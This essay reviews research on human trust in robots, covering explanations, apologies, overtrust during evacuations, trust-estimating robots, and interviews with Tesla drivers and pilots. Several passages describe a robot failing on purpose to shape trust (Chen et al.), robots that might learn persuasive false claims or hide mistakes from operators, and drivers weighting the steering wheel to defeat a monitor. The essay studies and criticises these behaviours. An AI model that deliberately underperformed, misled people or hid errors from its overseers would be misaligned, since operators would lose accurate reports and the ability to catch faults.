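The operator might not have to wait for a fire to find out whether the robot can still shut the valve if the robot could report that it had not done so for six months, or that it was only 60% confident it still could. Such a report might help people rely on the robot when it is right and take over when it is wrong, or it might just make them trust the robot more. To find out which, researchers need a robot that is sometimes wrong, and they have to record people's decisions as well as their trust ratings.

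### Explanations from a faulty robot

Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), analysed results from 140 people who each searched a simulated town with a robot scout. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then decided whether to spend about 30 seconds putting on protective gear. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died, and the team had to search the whole town again.

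Some people worked with a robot that was always right. Others worked with one whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen, which led the robot to call a dangerous building safe. The robot either gave only its verdict, added how confident it was, or listed what its sensors had detected.

| Robot | What it added to its verdict | Trust (1–7) | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
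| Faulty camera | Nothing | 4.31 | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty camera | Confidence | 6.15 | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty camera | Sensor readings | 6.07 | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Always right | Nothing | 6.39 | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Always right | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Always right | Sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 91.7% |

The faulty robot was wrong about one time in six, so a person who always obeyed it would have been right about 83% of the time. Without explanations, people did worse than that because they rejected some of its good advice. With explanations, they did better than 83%, so they must have caught some of its mistakes. This is good evidence that explanations can help people judge when to rely on a robot.

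However, explanations made the trust ratings less informative. Without explanations, people rated the faulty robot about two points below the perfect one. When both robots reported their confidence, the ratings were almost identical, at 6.15 and 6.18. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. That is reasonable, but a manager who saw only the ratings would not know that one robot needed a new camera. People who saw only confidence levels also felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although they could not tell from a percentage which sensor had failed.

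These explanations helped because the robot's confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong. Its other sensors still worked, and they sometimes contradicted the camera. A learning robot's confidence may be a less reliable warning, since learning can change it along with the robot's behaviour.

Suppose the packing robot gets 8% of its orders wrong and flags 20% of them as uncertain. If 90% of the mistakes are among the flagged orders, an operator who checks only those spends 40 minutes per 100 orders on checks and loses another 40 to missed mistakes. Checking everything would take 200 minutes. If an update then leaves only half of the mistakes among the flagged orders, the operator's total rises to 240 minutes, and they would do better to check every order.

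### Explaining a change of plan

A robot that has learned something new may surprise its partner even when its decision is right. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 82 people, who each went on a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. In training, the robot kept to the planned route and crossed a river by a bridge, but during the mission itself it turned off the route towards the riverbed.

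For half the participants, the robot gave regular updates and explained that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. For the others, it turned without saying anything. Participants then learned either that they had arrived two minutes early or that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed.

Trust fell after an unexplained detour but stayed stable after an explained one. Right after the detour, people rated the robot that explained itself 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the gap was still 0.8 points once they knew the result. Ratings differed by 1.6 points between missions that succeeded and missions that failed. The explanations did not make the mission feel like more work.

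When the mission failed, the explanation was wrong, because the riverbed had not fully dried up. Kox and colleagues found no sign that the explanation helped trust any less in that case, though with only about 20 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate difference. The result suggests that people may trust a robot more for giving a reason, even a false one.

The participants had to follow the robot whatever they thought of it, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation would have helped them decide better. In real work, the explanation might stop an operator from taking over needlessly when the river is dry, but it might also stop them from taking over in time when there is water in it.

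### What a learning robot could show

The robot in *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds and colleagues, 2019) had learned from human demonstrations to open medicine bottles, including some it had never seen. It combined a model of what its hand sensed with a model of the correct order of the steps. The researchers showed people different explanations of its behaviour and found that detailed, live displays of its decisions built more trust than written summaries.

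They also found that the explanations that most increased trust did not necessarily come from the parts of the system that contributed most to performance. A designer who chose a display because people trusted it could therefore leave out something that affects whether the robot opens the bottle.

Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. The robot's questions can sometimes narrow that gap. Suppose a robot arm is learning to assemble a chair and asks its teacher to choose between two movements. Both pick up the chair leg the same way but put it down in different places. The teacher can infer that the robot knows how to grasp the leg but not where it goes. A robot can also show its learning directly, for example by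 marking on a screen the places it has learned to reach.

In one case study, people taught a robot arm by moving it with their hands while it signalled what it was learning. This feedback improved the interaction for both the people and the robot.

| What the robot could show | Example | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence | "78% confident" that a building is dangerous | Better decisions with a faulty robot (Wang and colleagues) |
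| What its sensors detect | No gunmen on camera | Better decisions with a faulty robot (Wang and colleagues) |
| What it is deciding now | The next step in opening a bottle | More trust than with written summaries (*A tale of two explanations*) |
| Why it changed its plan | The river has dried up | Stable trust after a surprise (Kox and colleagues) |
| What it is learning | Where a chair leg goes | Better interaction with its teacher (Habibian and colleagues) |
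| What has changed since the last shift | A new way to grip glass | None |
| What it has forgotten | How to shut a valve | None |

The last two rows are probably the most useful to people who work with a learning robot every day. Forgetting is especially hard to report, because a robot does not automatically detect that it has lost a skill. The forgetful robot that students taught in Ayub and colleagues' study could have warned them that it had forgotten the first week's objects only if it had kept some of the old pictures to test itself on.

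Researchers would also have to check that people understood the warning. Habibian and colleagues say that measuring a person's working understanding of a robot is an open problem, and Wang and colleagues only asked people whether they understood. A better test might be to ask operators which of the next day's jobs the robot will get wrong, then compare their answers with what happens.

### Apologies and repeated mistakes

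Explanations won't prevent every mistake, so researchers have also studied what a robot can do after one. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 students at Virginia Tech work with a four-legged robot on two tasks inspired by construction sites. The robot delivered foam bricks for a wall in one task and reported how many bricks were left in storage in the other.

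In each task, the robot first succeeded and displayed a happy face. It then failed, as the researchers had planned, displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

| When people rated their trust | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
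| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Trust recovered 44% of its loss in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Everyone saw the apology, so some of this recovery might have happened without it.

Naderi and colleagues also looked at parts of the trust score separately. In the delivery task, ratings of how pleasant and communicative the robot was returned to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence and consistency reached only the low 60s. That difference makes sense because the robot had only apologised since its failure, so even the partial recovery in competence ratings was not based on any new performance.

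In *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, Wadley reports on a 2023 experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan. They had 240 people work with a robot that made several mistakes. After each mistake, the robot tried to repair trust with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. After three mistakes, none of these had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy.

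Fully restoring trust would not always be a good result. If the robot has failed three times and nothing about it has changed, people are right to trust it less than they did at the start, and a denial that restored their trust would mislead them. Lasting distrust is more worrying when the robot has improved. Esterwood warns that people may not give it a chance to show this, and Robert adds that workers may avoid the robot, perform worse without it and even lose their jobs as a result.

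A robot that learns by trial and error will run into this problem. If it fails one attempt in five, its third mistake comes, on average, on its fifteenth attempt. If it needs 100 attempts to learn the job, its partner may give up on it long before then. Its mistakes also come mostly at the beginning, which makes the problem worse. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Munjal Desai's group in which early drops in a robot's reliability reduced trust much more than later ones.

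A count of mistakes is also a poor guide to a robot's reliability without a count of attempts. The packing robot that gets 2% of its orders wrong will make its third mistake, on average, at order 150. At 200 orders a day, that is within the first day. Yet 2% is low enough for the operator to leave the robot alone. Showing the operator "3 mistakes in 150 orders" would probably help them judge the robot better than an apology after each mistake.

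Esterwood advises that a robot should master a new task before it tries to repair trust. Developers can let the robot make its early mistakes in a simulator, or in practice sessions where nobody needs the result. People may be more patient if they are guiding the practice themselves, as Chi and Malle's teachers were.

### Following a robot that has just failed

In other circumstances, people forgive a robot's mistakes too easily. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had volunteers follow a robot to a conference room, then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot when the alarm sounded, although half had seen it guide badly minutes before.

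In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. When it guided badly, it led people into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. After the alarm, it pointed to an exit at the back of the building, while exit signs marked the door people had entered through.

The researchers also ran smaller tests with different failures. In one, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told people that it had broken down. In another, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers across the main experiment and the smaller tests followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, the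 five who did not must have been among the 16 people in the smaller tests.

Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot guide badly. Even if a fifth of the population would refuse to follow such a robot, the chance that all 13 would follow it is about 5%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that many people will follow a robot after seeing it fail, but weak evidence that nearly everyone will.

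The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), a smoke alarm surprised people during an experiment, and about 95% followed a robot to a farther, less familiar exit. This makes the 2016 result more believable, although following a robot is overtrust only if the robot is wrong.

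People behaved quite differently in virtual emergencies. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes experiments in which people had to escape from a maze on a screen. After one bad experience with the robot, the number who chose to follow it fell by 50%. When only a $1 bonus was at stake, the number fell by 30%, and many people kept following a robot they said they no longer trusted because they thought bad guidance was better than none.

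The robot's physical presence may explain some of the difference between the maze and the building. Wagner and colleagues mention another experiment in which people threw books in the bin when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it did so by video. Whatever the reason, a trust rating from a calm simulation could be a poor guide to what a crew will do in a smoke-filled corridor.

Explanations can make overtrust worse. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, put people in a virtual office with a robot that first led them in a figure of eight around some desks. When the emergency began, a crowd ran toward one exit and the robot pointed to the other, which was equally far away.

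| What the robot displayed | Share of people who followed it |
|---|---|
| No message (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The same request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same request, because it was an emergency robot | 32% |
| The same request, because it knew the closest exit | 44% |

The empty reason in the third row may have had no effect, since its result did not differ significantly from that with no message. The last two messages made a significant difference, but the most persuasive one was untrue, because neither exit was closer. The robot had also just shown that it was bad at finding its way. Following it did no harm here, but Nayyar and colleagues warn that explanations may lead people to trust robots too much.

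An operator who has come to doubt a learning robot in calm conditions might still follow it in an emergency. In the staged fire, only a mistake during the emergency itself deterred people from following the robot. Scenario-based training would therefore need to include robot failures under realistic pressure, and a robot that has lost its way should make this obvious at the time.

### Robots that estimate their partner's trust

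Wagner and colleagues want robots to notice when people trust them too much and to discourage it. To do that, a robot has to estimate how much a person trusts it, which it cannot observe directly.

Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation* (2014), designed a robot that counts how often its operator interrupts it. They call the result an inverse trust metric, because the robot measures someone else's trust in it. After $n$ commands, the estimate is

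$$\text{Trust} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i c_i$$

where $c_i$ is +1 if the robot finished command $i$ without an interruption and −1 if the operator interrupted it. The weight $w_i$, between 0 and 1, reflects how serious the matter was. When the total reaches +5, the robot keeps its current behaviour. When it falls to −5, the robot tries something else and starts counting again.

Floyd and colleagues tested the method with simulated operators and a simulated robotic vehicle that could change its speed and the gap it left around obstacles. One operator cared about safety and interrupted after 95% of collisions. With this operator, the robot always settled on a gap of at least 0.4 metres. Another cared about speed and interrupted after only 5% of collisions. With that operator, the robot settled on speeds of at least 3.5 metres per second but sometimes tried to leave a gap of only 0.1 metres.

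The robot matched each operator's preferences, as its designers intended. But if a fast robot hits something on every run, the speed-focused operator interrupts 5% of the time, and every command has equal weight, the total will almost certainly reach +5 before −5. The robot will then classify its behaviour as trustworthy, as it would if the operator had stopped watching.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave their robot a different goal, which was to choose the actions with the highest expected total reward. They used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. In their trust-POMDP, the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot assigns a probability to each possible level of trust and updates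 these probabilities after each observation.

The robot had to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for something, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team scored 1 point if the robot moved a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team lost 4 points if the robot dropped the can and 9 if it dropped the glass, and scored nothing if the robot dropped a bottle or the person stepped in.

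The researchers used data from 222 people to model how trust rises after a success and falls after a failure, and how it affects the decision to step in. If a person thinks the robot will succeed with probability $b$, the model gives the chance that they let it continue as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}, \qquad x = b\,r_S + (1-b)\,r_F$$

where $r_S$ and $r_F$ are the points for success and failure. Trust raises $b$. For the glass, a rise in $b$ from 0.6 to 0.9 increases $P$ from 14% to 86%. For a bottle, it increases $P$ only from 65% to 71%. It therefore makes sense for a capable robot to build trust with the bottles before it reaches for the glass.

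Chen and colleagues compared the trust-POMDP with a strategy that ignored trust and went for the glass first. They tested both with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory. The robot never dropped anything. With the trust-POMDP, people stepped in to save the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory, and the teams scored significantly more points. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two strategies; the teams did better because the robot reached for the glass when people were ready to let it.

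The researchers then calculated what the robot should do if it would drop the glass 90% of the time. The team would lose an average of 7.8 points if the robot tried, so the person should step in. The researchers also lowered the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points and allowed the robot to fail on purpose.

The best strategy was to start with the can. If the person stepped in, the robot inferred that trust was already low and went for the glass next. If the person let it continue, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles before reaching for the glass. By then, the person was more likely to stop it. Failing with all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass.

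Over 10,000 simulated runs, this strategy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a strategy that maximised trust. The difference is small and no real person took part, but the test shows why a robot that maximises trust need not be the best partner.

Failing on purpose is a poor way for a robot to show someone that it can't carry a glass. Chen and colleagues considered it because their robot arm could not speak. A warning light would give the same message without making the robot appear to have trouble with bottles. Faked failures would also distort the records that engineers use to judge reliability, and operators who knew about them would find real failures harder to interpret.

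The method also assumes that the robot's abilities stay the same and that the robot has an accurate estimate of how likely it is to drop the glass. If learning had cut that chance from 90% to 1% but the estimate had not been updated, the robot would go on teaching people not to trust it with the glass, even though it now rarely dropped it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model could be extended to abilities that change.

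In a larger team, trust also spreads between people. The trust inference and propagation (TIP) model combines a person's direct experience of a robot with indirect experience through teammates. Researchers tested it on 15 pairs of people who searched for targets with two drones, and it tracked their trust significantly better than a simpler model. If one member of a rescue crew recommends a robot that learns, based on its work last month, a colleague may trust a version that is no longer in use.

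### Learning to be trusted instead of learning to deserve it

A robot rewarded for being trusted can earn the reward by doing its job better or by winning people over in other ways. The experiments suggest that the second can be easy. An apology restored about 40% of lost trust without any improvement in performance, and almost four times as many people followed a robot that falsely claimed to know the closest exit as followed one that gave no message. A robot that could try different messages and learn from people's reactions might discover such tricks without anyone intending it to.

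Floyd and colleagues' vehicle could change only its speed and its distance from obstacles, so it could not hide its mistakes from the operator. A robot with more freedom might learn to avoid interruptions by making its mistakes where the operator cannot see them. In the warehouse, a robot that still got 8% of its orders wrong but led the operator to stop checking would double the time lost.

Rewarding the team's results, as Chen and colleagues did, is safer, because the robot then gains nothing from trust that leads to a broken glass. But this depends on someone noticing the broken glass. If the robot gets its reward when the box leaves the building, and nobody learns that the order was badly packed until the customer returns it, the robot can still benefit from an operator who does not check its work.

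Developers can reduce the hazard by keeping the operator's approval out of the reward and by preventing the robot from learning to change how it reports its confidence. They can also inspect a random sample of orders before the operator sees them. If operators check fewer orders every month while the mistake rate in that sample stays at 8%, developers should stop the robot's learning and find out why operators are checking less.

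## What operators and professionals say in interviews and surveys

Laboratory trust scores come from people who knew a robot for a few hours and had little to lose. People who have depended on a machine for months can describe things those experiments could not show, such as what they do the morning after an update. But they may misremember or leave out what embarrasses them, and people who volunteer to talk about a machine often like it more than most users do. F-16 pilots, Tesla drivers and test users of a learning program have all described their trust to researchers, but none of them worked beside a robot that learned on site.

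### An assistant that learned from its user

Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008), in *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, studied test users of CALO, a software assistant that learned from its user, and identified eight themes that strongly affected their trust. They concluded that such an assistant could address most of the users' concerns if it could explain itself. CALO was not a robot, so its mistakes could waste a user's time but could not physically injure anyone.

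That is good evidence of what people want from a program that adapts to them, but weaker evidence that explanations would help them rely on it sensibly. Users know what bothers them, but they don't know how they would react to a wrong explanation. People who agree to test an unfinished program are also probably more patient than an employee whose manager installed it. If the program makes too many mistakes, explaining them will not make it worth using.

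### Fighter pilots and a system that does not learn

Collision with the ground is the leading cause of F-16 losses, according to Hickey. In 2014 the US Air Force began routinely using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which can take over the flight controls and pull the aircraft up without any action by the pilot. Auto-GCAS is a useful comparison because it does much the same job as a learning robot's verified monitor but does not learn, so pilots who doubt it cannot be worrying about what it has learned.

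In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) examined what led test pilots to trust the system. The pilots cared about "nuisance" activations, in which the system takes over when there is no danger. They also wanted it to pull up the way they would have. Training helped too, because it let them see for themselves that the system was reliable.

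False alarms matter so much because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a pilot would hit the ground once in 100,000 flights, and the system catches every such case but also takes over needlessly once in 1,000 flights. Over 100,000 flights, it would activate 101 times, and 100 of those would be false alarms. Almost every pilot who experienced an activation would therefore experience a false alarm, even though the system never misses a real emergency. Half of the activations would be genuine only if false alarms were as rare as emergencies.

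Most pilots therefore hear about a rescue second-hand. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the first F-16 the system was credited with saving, in Syria. By September 2016 the system had saved four lives, according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*. One of the rescued pilots had visited the test pilots and engineers who developed the system, and the Air Force released the cockpit footage.

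Footage like that gives other pilots a good reason to want the system switched on. But neither account measures how much the rescues changed anyone's trust, and a list of rescues is a poor guide to reliability unless someone also counts the crashes the system should have prevented. The Air Force also had a stake in whether the rescues increased trust. Wright-Patterson said the researchers hoped to see more such stories as they worked to improve trust in autonomous systems, though they also wanted to reduce whatever stops pilots from calibrating their trust.

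Nuisance activations, which the pilots disliked, could also be a problem with learning robots. When a robot learns to work faster and triggers its monitor more often, some of the interventions will look needless to the person beside it. That person may then look for a way to switch the monitor off, much as some Tesla drivers have done.

### Drivers whose cars change with an update

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, mainly on highways. Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta extended this to city streets, but the driver still had to supervise it constantly. Tesla sends new versions over the air, so these cars are comparable to robots that get frequent updates, not to robots that learn while they work.

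Between February and June 2022, Sina Nordhoff interviewed 103 users of driving automation for an average of over an hour each. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023), one of several papers based on these interviews, lists new software among the reasons drivers gave for switching the systems off. One driver tried every new version on the same stretches of road. If a version did something really bad a few times on one stretch, this driver stopped using it there and tried again after the next update. Others said they had mostly stopped using a bad release, or would do so.

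At least some drivers notice when an update makes the system worse. Several complained of "phantom braking", when the car brakes hard for no visible reason, and linked it to Tesla's switch from radar to cameras alone. One stopped using the system for about a month after the car suddenly slowed from 80 miles per hour to about 40.

Driving the same road again is a sensible test, but it can only catch frequent faults. If a new version fails at a junction one time in five, a driver who tries the junction five times has a 33% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If it fails one time in 50, the chance is 90%.

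Updates can build trust. In *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024), one driver described trusting the technology more with each update and clapping in the car when it managed a difficult left turn. Another driver, however, complained that whenever Tesla introduced something new, something else broke.

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker also searched the transcripts by computer for words about updates close to words about trust. They counted 167 cases involving high trust and five involving low trust. These counts probably aren't strong evidence that updates make people trust the car more. The search terms for updates included "improve", "improving" and "improvement", and the interviewers had asked what the systems could do to support drivers' trust. The search could therefore have counted an answer such as "I would trust it if they improved the braking"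 as linking updates to high trust. High trust also outnumbered low trust by about 16 to 1 across all the topics they searched for.

Drivers also have to relearn when to intervene. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024. One, a software engineer, said that after each update "you had to restart each trust again" and work out what the car could and could not do. Another had driven through certain junctions about a hundred times and said the car usually handled them the same way but occasionally did something different "out of the blue". When that happens soon after an update, a driver cannot easily tell whether the new version has changed the car's behaviour or an old, rare fault has recurred.

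The drivers got little formal help with this relearning. They told Mukherjee and colleagues that they had learned from videos, online posts, relatives and trial and error. In an earlier survey of Tesla drivers by Murat Dikmen, most said they checked several sources of information when their car received an update, but not the owner's manual. A factory worker whose robot has learned something overnight may have no sources to check, because no other robot has learned quite the same thing.

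Software updates also make research harder. Mukherjee and colleagues stopped recruiting at 17 people partly because new software would have meant comparing drivers' experiences of different versions. If a robot learns from each user, every interviewee could be describing a robot that behaves differently.

### What drivers say about trust and what they say they do

In the 2022 interviews, 93% of the drivers said they trusted Autopilot and none said they distrusted it. For FSD Beta, 42% said they trusted it and 36% said they did not. The drivers' accounts of how they drove fit these answers well.

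Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, report that 46 of the 103 drivers described taking their eyes off the road with Autopilot on, and 15 described letting their minds wander or nodding off. Twenty-one mentioned driving with their hands off the wheel. The car checks for hands by sensing force on the steering wheel, so some drivers hung a weight on it, including one who used stacks of pennies.

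Ignorance does not explain this behaviour. When Nordhoff and Hagenzieker tested the drivers' knowledge, 90% knew that Autopilot requires hands on the wheel and 79% knew that it does not make the car autonomous. Operators might likewise understand a warning that a robot has changed and still carry on as before.

With FSD Beta, 31 drivers said they stayed ready to take over. They had good reason to, because one had intervened 43 times in an 11-mile round trip. But 25 said the system made driving more work, and 19 said it was more stressful. Someone who takes over every quarter of a mile also gets plenty of practice. If updates reduced that to once every 500 miles, a person who drives 1,000 miles a month would practise only twice in that time, and might be looking at their phone when a later update made the system worse.

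This may have been starting to happen by the time of the 2024 interviews. FSD had left its more error-prone beta stage, and 15 of the 17 drivers put their use of it at 90% or more. One had briefly fallen asleep on the highway, and another said you could "zone out" during long drives. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because the two groups consisted of different drivers who answered different questions.

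People's statements about trust can also be a poor guide to how they behave. The driver who talked about zoning out also said, "I wouldn't say I rely on it." Another said they never fully trusted FSD and were always ready to take over, but used it for at least 90% of their driving. Both can be true, because a person can use a system constantly and still watch it closely. An employer who asked only about trust would not find out whether this driver was watching.

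The drivers described their own behaviour in interviews, and nobody compared their accounts with records from the cars. Some may have hidden bad habits, and others may have exaggerated to tell a good story. Tesla told FSD Beta users that their cars would send it driving data, so a researcher with access to that data could check whether drivers who say they distrust a new version take over from the software more often.

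Even with such a comparison, drivers often take over too early to learn whether the car would have coped. One described watching for a gap in oncoming traffic and being unwilling to find out whether the car would turn through it safely. That driver was right to take over, since a wrong guess could cause a crash, but people who distrust a machine therefore collect little evidence that it has improved. A company that counted every intervention as a failure would also underestimate its own software.

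The samples probably leave out the people who trusted these systems least. Nordhoff's interviewees, 91% of them men and 30% engineers, came largely from online groups for Tesla owners. Tesla had given early access to FSD Beta to club presidents and to drivers with high safety scores. Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed only active users with at least six months' experience, which excludes anyone who gave up after a bad update in the first few weeks. A worker who has to share a task with a robot may not have chosen it, and may be much less forgiving than these users.

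### Aviation professionals and imagined systems

EASA asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical scenarios because most people who may have to work with AI in aviation have not used the systems that regulators are now considering. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) presents the results. In one scenario, AI monitors a pilot's physiological data, and in another it supports a pilot who has to break off a landing. Others involve maintenance, crew scheduling and teaming with an AI system. *Aviation industry cautiously optimistic about AI, finds EASA survey* (Sampson, 2025) gives the sample size as 231 people.

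The professionals rated their comfort, trust and acceptance. EASA reports an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7 and calls this cautious optimism. Slides on the website of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) also give 4.4, but for an overall "ethical scale", and list acceptance separately, so the number may combine all three ratings. Either way, it is barely above the scale's midpoint of 4. Berlenga writes that the professionals had no very clear or certain opinion in any of the eight cases, which seems a better description than optimism.

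Two-thirds of participants refused to accept at least one of eight scenarios, but the average refusal rate per scenario could be much lower. If each person had a 13% chance of refusing any given scenario, independently of the others, about two-thirds would refuse at least one. The true average is probably somewhat higher than 13%, because a person who dislikes one use of AI is likely to dislike others.

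Some of the reasons the professionals gave for their scores concerned the systems themselves, including how well they perform, whether developers have properly defined where they may operate, and plain mistrust. Others concerned privacy, threats to jobs, and who would be accountable. The professionals also wanted developers to demonstrate safety and humans to keep control. According to ICAO's slides, 98% wanted regulation for teaming with AI, compared with 81% for a system that assigns airlines to airport terminals.

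These answers cast some doubt on the idea that trust can make up for missing proof, because many professionals who are unsure about a system ask for better evidence and stricter oversight before they will accept it. However, they were judging imagined systems and could not see one fail or save a life. None of the eight scenarios focused on AI that keeps learning after approval, so the survey cannot show whether they would trust such a system less than one that stays fixed.
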